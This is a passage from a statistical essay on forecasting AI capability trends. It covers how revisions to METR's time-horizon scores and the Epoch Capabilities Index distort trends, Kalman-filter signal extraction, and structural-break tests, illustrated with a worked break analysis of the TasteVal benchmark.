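Costa would need about 23 models scored on both tests to do the same with the study's other pair, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. With six models, the slope was 0.976 using log-odds, 1.312 using raw percentages and 1.984 using logarithms of the percentages, so whether the new test stretches the scale depends on the units. Because MMLU-Pro also requires different skills, Costa treats the comparison as a stress test of the method.

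This kind of stretch can create a false break in the trend. Suppose the true horizon doubles every 165 days on the old tasks, and an analyst uses scores from the old tasks through the end of 2025 and scores from the new tasks after that. The doubling time falls to 137 days where the two sets of scores join, and a good break test will detect the change. METR avoided this problem by remeasuring many older models on the new tasks.

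The problem returned in November, when METR added even longer tasks. Faisal reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is 16% shorter than 131 days. The previous change of tasks had shortened the doubling time by 21%, so the difference would not establish that progress had sped up during 2026, even if the two figures covered the same period.

### Correcting a mistake

METR's correction of 3 March 2026, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, fixed a mistake in fitting the success curve. Instead of maximising only the probability of a model's results, as METR explains, the fit had maximised this:

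10 × (log-likelihood of the results) − β²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results. The second term is a *regularization* penalty, which statisticians use to stop a fit from taking extreme values. Here it penalised steep curves, so every curve came out a little too flat. As with careless failures on easy tasks, the flatter curves raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which made the trend too steep. METR raised the 10 to 100,000, so the penalty now has no practical effect.

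A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at 131 days per doubling. The 131-day figure came out five weeks before the correction, so METR calculated it with the mistake in place.

Between late January and early March, a forecaster could have downloaded three different sets of scores for the same models: the 1.0 scores, the 1.1 scores and the corrected 1.1 scores. The move to 1.1 steepened the trend, and the correction then flattened it. The only new model performance behind either change came from METR's runs on new tasks.

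### Indices that rewrite their past

The Epoch Capabilities Index revises scores by design, because its joint fit makes each number depend on all the others. For example, suppose few models have scores on a benchmark, and the first fit puts its difficulty at 2.5. A model whose only score so far is 50% on this benchmark then has a capability of 2.5. Later, several well-measured models take the test and do worse than expected, so the next fit raises the difficulty to 2.6. The first model's capability also rises to 2.6, which is about two months of progress at 0.55 units a year, although the model itself has not changed. If it later gets a score on another benchmark, its revised capability will affect that benchmark's estimated difficulty, and therefore the capabilities of other models tested on it.

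A new fit can also change the slope of the whole index. If Epoch AI keeps Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150 in each new fit, the gap between them is always 20 points on the chart. When the estimated gap between the two models shrinks by 10% before scaling and the other estimated gaps stay the same, those other gaps grow by about 11% on the chart.

The newest fit uses the most information, so its revised scores are usually the best estimates of what each model could do, which is a good reason to accept them. But because of these revisions, a chart from last spring does not match one from today, even for models on both.

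*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well models design machine-learning experiments, is meant to keep old scores fixed as new models arrive. Jaffe and Sherburn rejected a joint fit partly because its standard form revises every model's score whenever new data come in. Their score is a *compute multiplier*. If the best human expert needs 20 hours on a graphics processor to reach a certain result and the model needs 10, the model scores 2.

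Weak models can't be compared directly with experts because they never reach even the experts' first result. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use three fixed references, GPT-4, the human experts and Claude Opus 5.0, and compare each model with the one closest in release date. They then convert the result into expert units, using ratios between neighbouring references that they estimate from models measurable against both.

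Those ratios are the weak point of the rule. A new model that falls within the range of two references gives another estimate of the ratio between them, so old scores stay fixed only if the set of linking models stays fixed. The ratios also vary up to ninefold between tasks. More generally, fixing scores preserves any error in a reference. After METR's regularization mistake, for example, past scores needed to change. Users can cope with either rule as long as they can find out which scores were public on a given date.

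### What an archive of vintages must hold

METR already keeps part of such a record. Its page shows the 1.0 and 1.1 series separately, links to the raw data and code, and lists updates by date. The entry for 3 March mentions the regularization mistake but not the old figures, so anyone who wants the February series has to find an old copy or put the mistake back into the code. The table lists what a full archive would need, with a case that shows why.

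| What to store | Why |
|---|---|
| Every published value, with its date | METR's series had three versions between January and March 2026 |
| Date of the score as well as date of the model | GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025, and METR added its score on 4 February |
| Version of the tasks, and some models' scores on both versions | Without common models, a stretched scale looks like faster progress |
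| Each success and failure, with the human times | These allow anyone to refit an old series with a new method |
| Scaffold, effort setting, token limit and rule on cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on the rule |
| Reason for each revision | A corrected mistake and a new set of tasks call for different treatment |

The second row is easy to overlook because charts place models by release date. A simulation that lets a forecaster use GPT-5.2's score in December provides the score eight weeks early. METR says a measurement usually takes at least one to two weeks, and scores for some models take much longer.

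An archive like this allows a fair test of a break-detection procedure. For each past date, the tester loads the series as it stood that day, runs the procedure and records whether it detects a break. Dropping the later models from today's series, as in a walk-forward check like Anthropic's on the AECI, is a different test if the earlier scores come from the latest fit.

Revisions can be large. GPT-5's published horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. In the 1.1 series it is about three and a half hours, which is almost three months further along a trend that doubles every 131 days. A procedure that detects a break at GPT-5 in the 1.1 series might not have detected one with the August data, so testing it on the revised series would make its detection delay look too short. Stark and Croushore (2002), in *Forecasting with a Real-time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, found a similar problem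 in economics, where forecast errors can look deceptively small on the latest data. They note that an index of leading indicators predicted industrial production much worse in real time than it appeared to after revision.

The last few points of any series need particular care because, in a single vintage, the older figures have been revised several times and the newest not at all. If first scores tend to come down later, as they did for METR's leading models in March, every vintage will end with an apparent acceleration. Comparing first scores only with other first scores removes that bias, and the Philadelphia Fed publishes a separate series of first releases that lets economists do this.

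The record of AI scores as they stood at each past date (their vintages) is short. METR first published time horizons in March 2025 and measured the earlier models after the fact, so no forecaster in 2023 or 2024 saw a horizon for GPT-4. A claim that a procedure would have caught the 2024 speed-up within a few months therefore rests on scores that nobody had at the time.

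## Separating the trend from the noise with a filter

How far a forecaster should move a noisy score towards the trend depends on how uncertain the measurement and the trend are. *Signal extraction* means estimating an unobserved trend from noisy observations, weighting each by its reliability. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, a 1960 algorithm that updates an estimate with each new observation. Economists use it to estimate quantities they can't measure directly, such as the output an economy can sustain.

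### A trend that can drift

It is easiest to work in doublings, meaning the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon in hours. One hour is 0, 8 hours is 3 and 16 hours is 4. The *local linear trend model* lets the usual straight trend line bend. statsmodels' *State space modeling*, a guide to a Python statistics library, writes it as three equations:

yₜ = μₜ + εₜ

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + νₜ + ξₜ

νₜ₊₁ = νₜ + ζₜ

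Here y is the measured horizon, μ is the true level of the trend, and ν is its slope, in doublings per period. The measurement error is ε, and ξ and ζ are random shocks to the level and the slope. All three are normally distributed with mean zero. A forecaster sees only y and has to infer the rest.

A surprising result could be an outlier (a large ε), a level shift (a large ξ), or a slope change (a large ζ). If ξ and ζ are always zero, the model reduces to a straight line. The textbook chapter *The local linear trend model* compares ν with a regression slope, which is fixed for the whole series, whereas ν can change from one period to the next.

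### One step of the filter

After each model, the filter stores its estimates of the level and the slope, the variance of each, and the covariance between them. When the next model arrives, it makes a prediction, compares it with the measurement, computes the gain and updates the estimates:

predicted level = last level + slope × time since the last model

surprise = measured level − predicted level

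K = P / (P + R)

new level = predicted level + K × surprise

P is the variance of the predicted level and R is the variance of the measurement error. The *gain*, K, is the share of the surprise that the filter treats as real movement.

Suppose the trend predicts 8 hours, or 3.0 doublings above one hour, with a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings. The measurement is 16 hours, or 4.0 doublings, with a standard deviation of 0.9, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 54 hours, nearly as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6. The gain is the prediction's variance divided by the total variance, 0.36/1.17, or 0.31. The measurement is one doubling above the prediction, so the estimate rises by 0.31 doublings to 3.31, or about 9.9 hours. The filter treats the rest of the difference as measurement error.

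The same surprise changes the slope estimate. If the true slope is steeper than the filter's estimate, the level will by now be higher than predicted, so errors in the two tend to go together. The slope estimate moves by the surprise times C/(P + R), where C is the covariance between the predicted level and the slope. With a covariance of 0.15, it rises by 0.13, from 1.71 to 1.84 doublings a year, and the doubling time falls from 7.0 months to about 6.5.

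Before this result, the forecast for a year later was 26 hours, and now it is 35. A forecaster who took the 16 hours at face value and kept the old slope would say 52. A smaller error bar would have justified a larger change:

| Standard deviation of the measurement, in doublings | Gain | Estimated horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 9.9 h | 6.5 months |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 11.3 h | 6.3 months |
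| 0.3 | 0.80 | 13.9 h | 5.9 months |
| 0 | 1.00 | 16 h | 5.6 months |

Even a perfect measurement shortens the estimated doubling time only to 5.6 months, because the level can be high without a steep slope. One result also barely reduces uncertainty about the slope. If the slope's standard deviation was 0.5 doublings a year before the noisy measurement, it is 0.48 afterwards.

The gain depends on the variances, not on the size of the surprise. In this example the surprise is 0.92 standard deviations, and one at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 36% of the time with no break. A surprise of three doublings would be 2.8 standard deviations, which is a good reason to doubt that the old trend still holds, but the filter would still treat 31% of it as real.

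### Uneven dates, uneven error bars and lower bounds

New models do not arrive on a schedule. *SpecKCast* (2026), a paper on making diffusion models run faster, notes that a Kalman filter can handle irregular gaps directly, because the length of the gap enters its equations. For a gap of Δ years, the variance of the predicted level is

P = V + 2ΔC₀ + Δ²W + aΔ + bΔ³/3

V and W are the variances of the level and the slope after the previous model, and C₀ is their covariance. The yearly variances of the shocks to the level and the slope are a and b. A longer gap between models makes the prediction less certain and the gain larger. If the slope has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings a year, that uncertainty alone gives the predicted level a standard deviation of 0.02 doublings after 16 days and 0.5 after a year.

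The same equations work with unequal error bars because the error variance R can differ for each model. In Epoch AI's data on the ECI frontier, the 90% interval for OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, is 5.1 points wide, while the one for o1, released three months later, is 2.8 points wide, so the error variance for o1-mini is more than three times as large. The o1-mini interval also extends much further below the estimate than above it, which a filter based on normal distributions does not account for.

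A filter also accounts for the time between scores. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 sixteen days later. That difference works out to 55 points a year, about four times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for the frontier since September 2024. At the Epoch AI rate, scores would rise only 0.6 points in sixteen days, so the filter treats the two scores almost as repeated measurements of one level and gives more weight to o3's, which has the narrower interval.

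The published intervals include errors that all models share, whereas R should cover only a model's own error, so a filter that sets R from them will react a little too slowly. The filter also assumes that errors average zero, which is not true of record scores.

Some results are only lower bounds, like the "at least 16 hours" that METR gave Claude Mythos Preview. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. The filter can replace the unknown surprise with its average size, given that the measurement would have come out above the bound:

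expected surprise = s × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (bound − predicted level) / s

Here s is the square root of P + R, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the measurement in the worked example had been "at least 16 hours" instead of exactly 16 hours, the expected surprise would be 1.58 doublings. The estimate would rise to 11.2 hours and the doubling time would fall to 6.3 months, both slightly bigger changes than with the exact measurement.

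The correction matters most when the trend's prediction exceeds the test's limit. If the trend predicts 64 hours with the same uncertainty, a result of "at least 16 hours" adds almost no information, and the estimate only moves to 65 hours. Treating 16 hours as an exact measurement would lower the estimate to 42 hours.

### How fast the slope may change

So far we have taken P as given, but it depends on how much the filter allows the trend to drift. The *signal-to-noise ratio* is the variance of the true changes divided by the variance of the measurement error. The table shows how three filters behave after processing many models in the simplest case, where one model appears each quarter, only the slope receives shocks, and measurement errors have a standard deviation of half a doubling.

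| Ratio | Typical quarterly change in the slope, in doublings a year | Share of a lasting slope change recognised after four models | Doubling time after one result that is a full doubling too high, starting from 7.0 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1600 | 0.05 | 18% | 6.7 months |
| 1/100 | 0.2 | 49% | 5.9 months |
| 1 | 2 | all of it | 3.3 months |

If the ratio is too low, the filter adjusts too slowly to a real break. If the true doubling time fell from seven months to four, then a year later the filter in the first row would still estimate 6.2 months, and the one in the second row 5.1. If the ratio is too high, noise moves the estimate too much. In the last row, a single fluke cuts the estimated doubling time by more than half.

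The ratio of drift to measurement error can hardly be estimated from a short series. The only information about drift comes from how the points depart from a straight line, and measurement error also makes them depart from it. If a series has only one lasting speed-up in five years, the forecaster also has to estimate the usual size of slope changes from a single example.

The usual way to estimate the variance of the drift is maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed data most probable. In *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, Stock and Watson (1998) showed that this method often estimates the variance as exactly zero. Applied to postwar US output per person, it implied that trend growth had never changed. Stock and Watson developed an estimator without this bias, and the upper end of its estimates implied that annual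 trend growth had fallen by 0.9 percentage points since the 1950s. A forecaster who fits a filter to a dozen AI models by maximum likelihood may likewise get a perfectly straight trend, even if progress has sped up.

Correcting for the bias can cause the opposite error. The natural rate of interest is the rate that neither stimulates the economy nor holds it back, and central banks follow estimates of it by Holston, Laubach and Williams. Buncic (2021), in *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams' estimates of the natural rate*, argues that these economists applied Stock and Watson's method incorrectly, which made the ratio much too large and gave their estimates of the natural rate an excessive downward trend.

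Many economists fix the ratio by convention. The Hodrick-Prescott filter, the best-known method for separating trend from cycle, is equivalent to the model in the table with a ratio of 1/λ, and the custom for quarterly data is λ = 1600. Hodrick and Prescott got this number by assuming that a large quarterly movement in the cycle is about 5% and a large change in trend growth is about one eighth of 1%, since (5 ÷ 1/8)² = 1600. Hamilton (2018), in *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, instead estimated λ from the data for 13 US series and got values between 0.02 and 9.6.

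Hamilton's estimates do not show that AI forecasters should use a ratio near 1, because quarterly output has real ups and downs that last for several quarters, and a model with only a trend and random error treats them as part of the trend. Copying 1600 from economics would be no better justified. A forecaster can run the filter with several ratios and report how much the answer changes, or choose one based on a view of how often progress has changed pace in comparable technologies, but much of the conclusion will depend on judgement either way.

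### The newest point is the least certain

A *filtered* estimate uses only the data up to its own date, while a *smoothed* estimate uses the whole series. A forecaster looking back at 2024 can use the scores of 2025 models to judge whether a high score was the start of a change in trend. The latest model has no later scores to draw on, so its filtered and smoothed estimates are the same, but the smoothed estimate will be revised as new models come out. If the trend model is right, the variance of that revision is the variance of the filtered estimate minus the variance of the revised smoothed estimate.

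With a ratio of 1/100 and errors of half a doubling, the filtered level has a standard deviation of 0.30 doublings, which falls to about 0.17 once enough later models exist. The current slope is harder to estimate because it keeps drifting, which makes older models less and less informative about it. As a result, its standard deviation never drops below about 0.43 doublings a year, however long the series. With an estimated slope of 1.71 doublings a year, the 95% range for the doubling time is roughly 5 to 14 months.

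The classic evidence on this problem comes from Orphanides and van Norden (2002), who found in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time* that later revisions to the output gap were about as large as the gap itself. They used eight methods of removing the trend from US output to estimate the gap for each quarter from 1966 to 1997, first with the data available at the time and then with the data as of early 2000.

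Orphanides and van Norden also split each revision by cause. The table gives the results for three of the methods, in per cent of output. The revision rows are root mean squares, a kind of average size, so the figures for each cause do not add up to the total.

| | Hodrick-Prescott | Watson | Harvey-Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the final gap | 1.65 | 2.37 | 2.17 |
| Total revision | 1.83 | 2.78 | 1.82 |
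| From revised output data | 0.66 | 1.19 | 0.66 |
| From re-estimating the model | none | 1.68 | 0.37 |
| From seeing later quarters | 1.60 | 1.03 | 1.44 |

The Harvey-Clark method adds a business cycle to the local linear trend model. Most of its revisions came from later data, so even perfect first releases of output data would not have prevented them. The Watson method assumes that trend growth is constant apart from one-off shifts in level. Growth slowed over those decades, but the method's estimates reflected this late. Each new stretch of data lowered the estimate of the supposedly constant rate, so the method kept revising its past estimates of the output gap in the same direction.

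For six of the eight methods, the typical revision exceeded the standard deviation of the final gap. The real-time gap had the wrong sign in 22 to 49% of quarters, depending on the method. Every method underestimated the gap on average around business cycle peaks, when a central bank most needs the number. Adding inflation data to the model did not help, because the extra parameters introduced more errors. Federal Reserve staff, who could also use judgement, did no better in the 1980s and early 1990s, when their revisions were 1.16 times as large as the standard deviation of the gap.

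An unreliable estimate can still be useful if its error bars are accurate. *Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?*, a paper on the website of Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research, argues that economists had paid too much attention to single figures and too little to the uncertainty around them. The Harvey-Clark method's standard errors implied a typical revision of 1.75, close to the actual 1.82. The Watson method's standard errors implied 1.88, but the actual figure was 2.79. A filter that allows the slope to drift gives wider intervals, but the constant-growth model's narrower intervals understated the uncertainty.

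AI capability series should be less affected by one part of this problem. A recession can depress output for years and look like a slower trend, whereas much of the error in a time horizon is specific to one model, and results from the next few models can reveal it. But Orphanides and van Norden had more than a hundred quarters of data, several times the length of METR's frontier series.

### The argument over the Hodrick-Prescott filter

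Besides the choice of λ, Hamilton objects that the usual version of the filter is smoothed, so its trend at any date depends on data from after that date. For US stock prices, the smoothed version gives an almost flat trend through the 2000s and treats the 2008 crash as a temporary dip. The filtered version, which uses only past prices, puts much of the crash into the trend, because an observer in early 2009 could not have known that prices would recover.

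The filter can also create patterns that aren't in the data. Stock prices are close to a *random walk*, a series whose changes are unpredictable, yet after filtering they appear to move in smooth, predictable cycles. Hamilton would instead regress each quarter's value on four consecutive quarterly values, the latest from two years earlier, and treat the part that the regression fails to predict as the cycle. For a random walk, this amounts to the change over the past two years.

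Diebold (2016) welcomed the paper and pointed out that economists had known about the false cycles for decades. Moura (2022) replied in a comment that the regression shares the filter's main faults. Its two-year horizon is as arbitrary as the filter's λ, and its trend lags behind the data by construction. Moura also showed that the regression, like the filter, produces a predictable cycle when applied to a random walk.

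The objection that the Hodrick-Prescott filter creates false cycles matters less for AI data. The filter is the best method when departures from the trend are purely random, and Hamilton objects that economists use it to study departures they believe have a pattern. Measurement errors in benchmark scores are much closer to random, and a forecaster wants to remove them rather than study them. The objection about the end of the series still applies in full.

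Hamilton's regression has five coefficients, too many to estimate from a dozen or so models. The two-year change is simpler and easy to use as a measure of pace, but one year after a lasting speed-up it shows only half of the increase, about the same as the filter with a ratio of 1/100. It is also more sensitive to outliers because it uses only the first and last points. If the newest result is one doubling too high, the estimated doubling time falls from seven months to 5.4, compared with 5.9 for the filter.

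### Filters and AI capability data

No one seems to have published a Kalman filter for METR's time horizons, the ECI or any other frontier series. The nearest uses in AI are for other purposes. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026), for example, uses one to track a deployed AI agent's health score and how fast that score is getting worse.

Analysts mostly fit fixed curves to the frontier. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in April 2026, it compared eight curves, each fitted by unweighted least squares. Unweighted fitting gives a horizon whose interval spans a factor of 12 as much influence as a well-measured one. Nguyen and Fithian leave release dates out of their estimates, so the scores of models released around the same time do not help to correct each other.

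The closest thing to signal extraction on these data is a blog post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. It estimates task difficulty, each model's ability and the trend in ability together, using the individual successes and failures on METR's tasks. A model with uncertain results therefore has less influence on the trend, as it would in a filter. But the trend has to follow one of four shapes chosen in advance. All four fitted the data about equally well, and their forecasts differed widely. The average forecast date for reaching a one-month horizon was September 2028 with a straight line and November 2027 with a quadratic curve.

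When the author added the older models, the data showed a kink that a single smooth curve fit poorly. A local linear trend could bend there without anyone choosing the location or shape of the bend beforehand, but how sharply it bent would depend on the signal-to-noise ratio.

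## Testing a past record for a change of slope

A filter spreads any change of pace over many models. A break test instead checks whether two trend lines, one before some date and one after, fit a finished record significantly better than a single line. Economists usually learn the subject from Hansen's (2001) *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, which covers tests for a break at an unknown date, ways to estimate the date, and tests that distinguish a broken trend from a series that drifts at random.

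### One line against two

The economist Gregory Chow proposed the basic test in 1960, for a date that the analyst fixes in advance. The analyst fits one line to all the points, then separate lines to the points before and after the date, and adds up the squared errors in each case. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

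F = ((S₁ − S₂) / k) / (S₂ / (n − 2k))

S₁ is the squared error with one line, S₂ is the squared error with two, and n is the number of models. A line has two coefficients, a level and a slope, so k is 2. The numerator is the error removed per extra coefficient. The denominator is the remaining error divided by n minus the number of coefficients in the two lines.

If a second line halves the squared error in a series of 12 models, then F = (0.5/2)/(0.5/8) = 4. The *p-value*, the chance of an F at least that large when there is no break, is about 6%, just above the usual 5% cutoff.

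Two separate lines need not meet at the date, so F can be high because of a slope change, a level shift or both. The alternative is one line that bends:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Here t is the release date, T the date of the bend and c the change in slope. This line cannot jump, so if the real series jumps up by J when its slope rises by c, the fit tends to put the bend where the old and new lines cross, which is J/c before the jump. A jump can therefore make a speed-up seem to start earlier than it did.

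### When the date comes from the data

Analysts rarely fix a date in advance. They test the point where a chart seems to turn. A sound test accounts for this by computing F for every possible date and comparing the largest value, which statisticians call *sup-F*, with a higher threshold than for a date fixed in advance. Donald Andrews published such thresholds in 1993.

*Searching for a Break in GNP* (Christiano, 1988) shows how much higher the threshold has to be. Some economists believed that the trend in US output had broken after the war, perhaps at the oil shock of 1973. Christiano fitted a model with an unbroken trend to 158 quarters of data. He then generated 1,000 artificial series from the model, drawing the shocks at random from its errors, and calculated F at every date in each series. None of these series contained a break, so their F values give the false alarm rate of any threshold.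 This is a bootstrap, like the one METR uses for its confidence intervals, except that it simulates data from a trend without a break.

| How the analyst chooses the date | F needed for 5% significance |
|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, textbook threshold | 3.1 |
| Fixed in advance at mid-sample, bootstrap threshold | 5.5 |
| Largest F over all dates, bootstrap threshold | 10.2 |

An analyst who took the largest F and used the textbook threshold would have found a break in 98% of the artificial series. In the real data the largest F was 6.14, in early 1950. Its p-value would have been 0.5% if the date had been fixed in advance, but was more than 40% after allowing for the search over dates.

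Searching a shorter period only partly solves the problem. When Christiano searched only the six years from 1973 to 1978, with thresholds that were correct for a fixed date, the false alarm rate was still about 20%. Even a researcher who tests 1973 alone may have got that date from someone who had looked at the whole chart. The same goes for anyone who fits METR's trend from 2024 because it looks steeper from there.

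Andrews's thresholds do not suit AI trend lines. They assume that the explanatory variables behave the same way throughout the sample (Hansen 2012, *Structural Breaks*), but the explanatory variable in a trend line is release date, which only increases. Tests that rely on these thresholds also report far too many breaks in small samples. In Hansen's example, a regression for US output from 1960 to 2011, Andrews's method gives a p-value of 0.008 and a bootstrap gives 0.106.

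The threshold from a bootstrap depends on the model used for a series with no break. When Christiano used a model in which every shock to output is permanent, the threshold rose from 10.2 to 12.7, because permanent shocks produce apparent breaks more easily. Departures from an AI capability trend may also persist, since a good AI model often helps its developer build the next one. If they do, a bootstrap that shuffles the errors as if they were unrelated would set the threshold too low.

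Sup-F is also of little use for the newest results. Hansen recommends searching only the middle 70% of a sample, because a line can fit almost any two or three points. In a series of 17 models, that rules out finding a break at the last two or three. Andrews later devised a test for this case. It compares the errors of the last few observations with those of every earlier run of the same length. With 17 models and runs of three, there are only 12 earlier runs, so the newest run would have the largest errors by luck about one time in 13. The false alarm rate therefore cannot get much below 8%.

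### Dating a break and allowing for several

The break date is usually estimated as the date that leaves the smallest squared error (Harvey and Leybourne, 2013, *Break Date Estimation for Models with Deterministic Structural Change*). When two separate lines are fitted, this is also the date with the largest F statistic.

The econometrician Jushan Bai derived a confidence interval for the date of a break. Its width is proportional to the variance of the errors divided by the square of the change, so a break half as large has an interval four times as wide. Elliott and Müller later argued that Bai's intervals are too narrow for small and moderate breaks. In Hansen's regression for US output, the estimated date is the end of 1980, and Bai's 90% interval runs from spring 1979 to spring 1982. The interval from Elliott and Müller's method runs from 1981 to the end of the data in 2011 and does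 not contain the estimate.

Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (1998). In a long series with two breaks, a search for one will find one of the two. The analyst can split the series there, test each part, and then re-estimate the first date using only the data on its side of the second break. A forecaster needs only the last break, and so keeps splitting and testing the most recent part. A short series quickly runs out of data this way. Fitting two breaks requires estimating eight numbers, the slopes and intercepts of three lines plus two dates, from perhaps 17 models.

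Many analysts skip the test and compare models with an *information criterion*, which adds a penalty for complexity to a measure of error. The model with the lower total wins. The two common ones are

AIC = n ln(S/n) + 2p

BIC = n ln(S/n) + p ln n

where S is the squared error and p is how many numbers the model has to estimate. A break date does not fit this scheme well, because searching over many dates usually improves the fit more than one ordinary coefficient would. Hansen (2009), in *Averaging Estimators for Regressions with a Possible Structural Break*, showed that the correct penalty is non-standard and depends on unknown quantities. Counting the date as one more coefficient therefore favours a break too often. Hansen recommends averaging the forecasts with and without a break, using an approximate version of the correct penalty to set the weights.

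Modeling a real break may not improve a forecast, because splitting the data leaves fewer points for estimating the current slope. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, tested for breaks large enough to make up for that loss. In a large set of economic series, such breaks were much rarer than the standard tests suggest.

### A worked case: TasteVal

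Jaffe and Sherburn applied the full procedure to their benchmark, TasteVal, in October 2026. TasteVal has eight machine-learning research tasks. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs them on one GPU for up to 40 hours. Each model attempts each task six times. The trend uses the 17 of 20 models that were at the frontier of AI in general when they came out. These models don't quite form a frontier series in the usual sense, because GPT-5.4 scored below the earlier GPT-5.2.

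The compute multiplier, which compares a model's use of processor time with the best human expert's, rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.30 for Claude Opus 5.5. A straight line on a logarithmic scale explains 82% of the variation, but the points lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, as they would if growth had been slow and then fast.

Jaffe and Sherburn calculated F at each of the 12 release dates with at least three models on each side. The largest F was 26.5, on 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 came out. Two lines explain 96% of the variation, 14 percentage points more than one line. With these rounded percentages, the formula gives (0.14/2)/(0.04/13), or about 23, which is close to 26.5.

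The p-value comes from 3,000 simulated series without a break, each made by adding randomly drawn errors to the single line. The same search found an F of 26.5 or more in fewer than one in a thousand of them. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break (95% interval 6.6 to 54 months) and every 3.0 months after it (1.7 to 5.0).

The date of the break is much less certain than the change of pace. Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times and searched for the date again each time. The break fell on GPT-5.2 in only 48% of the draws, on GPT-5.4 in 20%, and on Claude Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.5 in most of the rest. Fixing the date at 11 December narrows the interval for the recent doubling time only to 2.3 to 4.8 months, so most of the uncertainty about the current pace does not come from the date.

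The scores help explain why the date varies. A line through the six models before GPT-5.2 reaches about 0.13 in mid-December 2025. GPT-5.2 scored 0.28, more than twice that, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.21. Depending on which tasks a draw includes, GPT-5.2 can look like the start of a new trend or a lucky result on the old one.

The jump at GPT-5.2 does not explain the speed-up. Jaffe and Sherburn's median estimate of the recent doubling time was 2.7 months when they fitted two separate lines and 2.5 months when they fitted one bent line. It stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months under every other variation, including one that compared all the models directly with the human experts. At least 91% of draws contained a significant break in every variation except the one that removed the two newest models, where the share was 82%.

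### A break in one measure and not the other

The same runs also produce a *performance multiplier*, which is the model's final score, without adjusting for processor time, on a scale where a weak baseline solution scores 0 and the best human expert scores 1. A single line fits it with an R² of 0.83 and a doubling time of 14.6 months (interval 8.4 to 29.8). Its largest F is 7.2, also on 11 December 2025, and the bootstrap p-value is 0.12.

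If the date had been fixed in advance, an F of 7.2 with 17 models would have a p-value of about 0.8%. Testing only 11 December because the compute multiplier broke there would still take the date from the data. Both measures come from the same runs, so a lucky set of results for GPT-5.2 raises both.

A p-value of 0.12 doesn't establish that performance grew steadily either, because with so few models the test could easily miss a moderate speed-up. But a lack of data is probably not the whole explanation, because the relation between the two measures has changed.

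| | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | June 2023 | December 2025 | 2026 |
| Performance multiplier | 0.22 | 0.70 | 1.14 |
| Compute multiplier | 0.03 | 0.28 | 2.30 |

In the 30 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, performance rose 3.2-fold and the compute multiplier rose ninefold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, in less than a year, performance rose 1.6-fold and the compute multiplier rose eightfold. The same proportional gain in final score now corresponds to a much larger saving in processor time.

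Flattening learning curves would produce this pattern. Late in a 40-hour run, an expert spends many hours on each small improvement, so a model with a slightly higher final score has in effect saved a lot of time. The compute multiplier could then start growing much faster while final scores kept improving at their old pace. Shortening the runs from 40 hours to 10 brings the two trends closer together, which fits this explanation. The doubling time for performance shortens to 11.6 months, and the recent doubling time for the compute multiplier lengthens.

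Part of the change also seems to come from how newer models work. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved on their chosen solution after the first 30 hours, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1. Older models such as o1 often spent the rest of the budget adjusting the settings of their first working solution.

The break therefore supports the claim that models' efficiency in using experiments has been improving much faster than before. This efficiency is the right measure for estimating how much research a fixed stock of processors can yield, and the faster rate would bring some forecasts of superintelligence forward by more than a year. The break is weaker evidence that models' best research results are improving faster.

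A general speedup in AI progress does not explain the break either. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the search with each model's ECI score in place of its release date. The compute multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points up to GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points after that, with a p-value of 0.003. A general speedup would have made the compute multiplier and the ECI rise faster together, without changing the relation between them.

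### The acceleration of 2024

TasteVal has only six models from before December 2025, too few to test for an earlier break. Evidence of a speed-up in 2024 comes from other series.

| Series | Pace before and after | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ECI, by Epoch AI | 8.3 to 15.5 points a year | 8 April 2024 | bent line, compared with a straight one by AIC and BIC |
| Capability scores of Ho and colleagues | 0.352 to 0.689 units a year | April 2024 | two-part line, with a rule of thumb for the ratio of the slopes |
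| METR's horizons, by Epoch AI | 40% faster | October 2024 | bent line |
| METR's horizons, in the original paper | doubling time from 7 months to 4 | 2024 | separate line from a chosen starting date |

These are all fits of two lines, with various arguments for preferring two lines to one. Unlike TasteVal's break test, none compares its result with what the same search would find in series without a break.

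Ho and colleagues report an acceleration when the later slope is at least twice the earlier one. The ratio they found was 1.95, so by their own rule they did not detect one. The rule is also prone to false alarms. On artificial data with no acceleration, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the period covered. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and suggest using it only to flag cases for further study. Their result adds little to the public ECI result, which comes from applying the same method to an updated version of the same data.

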